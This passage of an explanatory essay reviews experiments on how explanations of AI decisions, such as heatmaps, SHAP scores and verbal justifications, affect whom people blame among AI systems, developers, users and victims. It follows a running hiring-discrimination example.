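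Discrimination can also consist of unequal outcomes between groups. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that explanations of this kind are poorly suited to making an initial case of discrimination under EU law, because they are not designed to show whether different groups get equal outcomes. To find that out, Herbert or an auditor would have to compare the system's recommendations for many Black and white applicants. The comparison needs no attribution scores, although a suspicious score in April's case might prompt somebody to make it.

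## How explanations change whom people blame

If April learns that she lost the job because of her race and gender, she will probably blame someone without first deciding which philosophical account of responsibility is right. Her friends, Herbert's colleagues and perhaps a jury will probably do the same. An explanation of the system's ranking could influence their judgements whether or not it gives Herbert the knowledge he needs to be responsible.

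### The worry that explanations protect designers

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations could make it harder to trace responsibility back to people, although many researchers recommend them for that purpose. Their argument concerns systems that make decisions and explain them afterwards, for instance with LIME or a saliency map.

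When people blame someone, they usually consider the person's reasons. If a system appears to give reasons, people may see it as an agent that acted on those reasons, and blame it if they are bad. It may also seem responsible for its actions because it can apparently explain them. Explanations can also make a system look more capable, and people tend to blame whoever could have prevented a harm. If they direct their anger at the software, they may overlook the company that designed it.

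Lima and colleagues also worry that explanations could shift blame onto the people a system makes decisions about. Some researchers promote explanations as a way for a refused loan applicant to contest the decision or get a better one next time, which suggests she has some control over the system. But if the explanation is that she lacks collateral, she may have no way of getting any, and others could still see the refusal as her responsibility to fix. Designers choose which explanations to provide, so they could exploit both effects to escape blame.

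In the French loan study, Shapley values gave people a false sense that they could change the outcome. This supports part of the argument, but the study did not measure whom people blamed. In 2022 there was good evidence that people blame AI systems for harm, but the claim that explanations would increase this blame was an inference.

### The mushroom experiments

Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Reasoning in a Digital Age*, used two online experiments to test whether explanations affect blame. In the first, 410 people decided which of 15 photographed mushrooms to pick for a meal, with help from an app that classified each mushroom. The app also showed 202 of them a Grad-CAM heatmap and example pictures, while the other 208 saw only the classification.

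Participants then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous, causing nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea. They rated how much they blamed the AI and themselves, from 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("the greatest possible amount of blame").

The second experiment had 501 participants and used ten mushrooms and a similar story. It showed heatmaps and example pictures to separate groups. A third group saw highlighted regions labelled with the visual concepts the network had detected there, and a fourth saw no explanations.

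The table shows the average ratings, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) in brackets. Each effect size is the difference from the group without explanations, measured in standard deviations.

| | Blame of the AI | Blame of oneself |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no explanation | 4.15 | 5.34 |
| First experiment: Grad-CAM and examples | 3.72 (−0.25) | 5.53 (+0.14) |
| Second experiment: no explanation | 4.72 | 4.61 |
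| Second experiment: Grad-CAM | 4.53 (−0.12) | 4.71 (+0.07) |
| Second experiment: examples | 4.62 (−0.06) | 4.95 (+0.25) |
| Second experiment: labelled regions | 4.60 (−0.08) | 4.74 (+0.10) |

In the first experiment, people who had seen explanations blamed the AI less (p = 0.012), which is the opposite of what Lima and colleagues feared. The effect was small, and these people did not blame themselves significantly more.

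The second experiment did not replicate the reduction, and none of its differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, no group saw heatmaps and examples together, and the margins of error, about 0.24, are wide enough to allow a reduction as large as the first. For all three kinds of explanation, the 95% confidence intervals do exclude an increase of more than 0.2 standard deviations in blame of the AI.

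Of these explanations, Grad-CAM is a feature attribution but the example pictures are not. The labelled regions combine a kind of saliency map with information about what the network detected. The first experiment always showed a heatmap and examples together, so either could have caused the reduction in blame.

Neither experiment tested whether participants could predict the app's classifications. In the second, participants rated whether they could have recognized the error in the story, averaging 2.67 out of 5. But the story included no picture of the mushroom and no heatmap, so they could only guess from their general experience with the app.

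### Duty and capacity to prevent the harm

Mara and colleagues interpret their results with the Path Model of Blame, a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. According to this model, when a harm is unintentional, people consider whether each party had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it.

Participants' comments fit the model well. One person accepted blame because they could have asked an expert to check the mushroom. Another wrote that "developers must check their app", and a third blamed the friend for not checking what he ate.

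The ratings support the model only weakly. People who thought they could have recognized the error blamed themselves slightly more (a correlation of 0.17). Those who considered the AI responsible for its actions blamed it more (0.30). These correlations don't show that beliefs about duty or capacity caused the blame.

People's ratings of whether the AI had free will or a mind of its own were almost unrelated to how much they blamed it, though people who gave higher ratings also tended to see it as more responsible. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. However, Mara and colleagues tested the effect of explanations only on how much people blamed the AI and themselves, so their results don't show whether explanations lead people to blame developers less.

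### Explanations in words

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested this more directly in three experiments with 1,153 people. In the first, a company's AI rejected a job applicant named Taylor. Depending on the version, the AI gave no explanation, or the explanation was that she lacked experience or that she was a woman. In the other two, a hospital's AI gave a patient low priority, and in some versions the patient died. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the organization using it deserved.

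Across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation had no clear effect on how much people blamed anyone. An explanation that exposed discrimination increased blame for the developer most, for the organization somewhat less, and for the AI hardly at all. This is encouraging for April, because the explanation led people to blame the humans involved.

How much participants blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could deserve blame. The experimental conditions alone accounted for 3% of the variation in how much they blamed it, and adding their written comments about whether machines can deserve blame and related points raised the figure to 44%. Participants who wrote that the machine was to blame also blamed its developer slightly more, so blaming the AI did not seem to replace blaming people.

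These explanations were short sentences, not attribution scores. "Because Taylor is a woman" resembles an attribution that lists only the most important feature, but readers don't have to interpret it. A negative score for gender, shown as one bar among several, might have less effect because many people would misread it or not notice it.

The wording that accompanies an attribution could also affect whom people blame. In *Mindful Explanations*, Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers often describe models with verbs such as "consider", as when they write that an algorithm considers certain features important. In their experiment, 199 people read about a farm's AI that chose a polluting fertilizer and made many people ill. Some read that the AI "can make decisions" and "considers" the pollution. Others read that it performs calculations and that information about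 the pollution influences its output, and others got no explanation. Two more groups read about a humanlike robot.

Compared with no explanation, the mental verbs raised people's ratings of how aware the AI was of the harm by 0.84 standard deviations. This supports the first step of the 2022 argument, that explanations can make a system seem more like an agent. The next step had much less support, because ratings of the AI's responsibility hardly differed at first.

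The researchers then told participants that the AI's creators had known about the pollution. People generally lowered their ratings of the AI's responsibility, but those who had read the mental verbs did not. Hindennach and colleagues conclude that such wording conceals human responsibility. But the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.17 to 1.08 standard deviations, so the difference could be due to chance.

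### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half also saw feature attributions, in the form of SHAP scores. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible the AI was for the outcome, with items such as "The AI should get credit for most of what was accomplished".

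The paper concludes that explanations shift responsibility towards the AI, but the correlation between seeing SHAP scores and considering the AI responsible was only 0.10, which could easily be chance in a sample this size. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more responsible, with a correlation of 0.63. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the SHAP scores, not the transparency ratings, which are close to ratings of felt understanding. Someone who liked the AI might have rated it highly on everything.

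The experiment also measured credit for an outcome in which nobody was harmed or to blame. Still, it raises a practical concern because people who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

Other recent experiments examine blame without varying explanations. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as playing a leading part in the harm. Adding a developer to the story mainly lowered ratings of the human user's causal responsibility. This is some evidence against the idea that people will overlook the developers of an AI that seems to act on its own.

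Blame placed on an AI can later shift to the victim or the user. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a cloned voice convincing a couple that someone had been kidnapped. About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. If explanations did lead people to blame an AI, the victim could end up with less compensation.

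Information about an AI's errors can also affect blame. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) summarizes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI had also missed it, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 34% when jurors also learned how often scans the AI had cleared turned out to be abnormal. An error rate doesn't explain a particular output, but it may help jurors judge how hard the bleed was to detect.

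### Why a change in blame may not be an improvement

A judgement about blame is better founded the more closely it reflects who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, and who knew enough to do so. These experiments had no correct answer to check people's ratings against. In the first mushroom experiment, people given explanations blamed the AI less on average. Many philosophers think current AI systems can't deserve blame, and if they're right, the lower rating is closer to the truth. But people could have given it for a bad reason, such as liking the app more because it seemed open about how it worked.

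Everyone in that experiment read the same story, so the explanations added no information about the poisoning itself. But if the explanations made the app's errors easier to spot, users with explanations would have been better able to prevent the harm and might have deserved more blame for failing to. Testing this would require measuring how well people spotted errors with and without the explanations and comparing the results with their ratings of blame, which Mara and colleagues did not do.

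If explanations have made a user overconfident, she might blame herself for missing an error that no heatmap could have revealed, and other people might blame her too. This would be what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame for a system's failure.

The discriminatory explanations in the 2023 experiments are a better case because they gave people a morally relevant fact, that Taylor's gender was the reason for the decision in the story. Attributions from real systems can be wrong. If a company's software cited lack of experience when gender was the real reason, people would be judging from a false account and would probably blame its developers no more than if it had given no explanation.

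An explanation can also reduce blame by being persuasive. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in which robots had to break one norm to follow another. People disapproved less when a robot justified its action by citing the norms and values it upheld than when it only explained why it had acted. A good justification should sometimes change people's minds, but lower disapproval isn't enough to show that the robot's justification was sound.

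Researchers could separate these possibilities by controlling how informative the explanations are, as Baer and colleagues did with their heatmaps. One group would see heatmaps that reveal the app's errors, and the other would see equally convincing heatmaps that do not. Both groups would try to spot errors, then judge who was to blame for one. If the two groups blamed the user equally, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to what the user could have learned from it.
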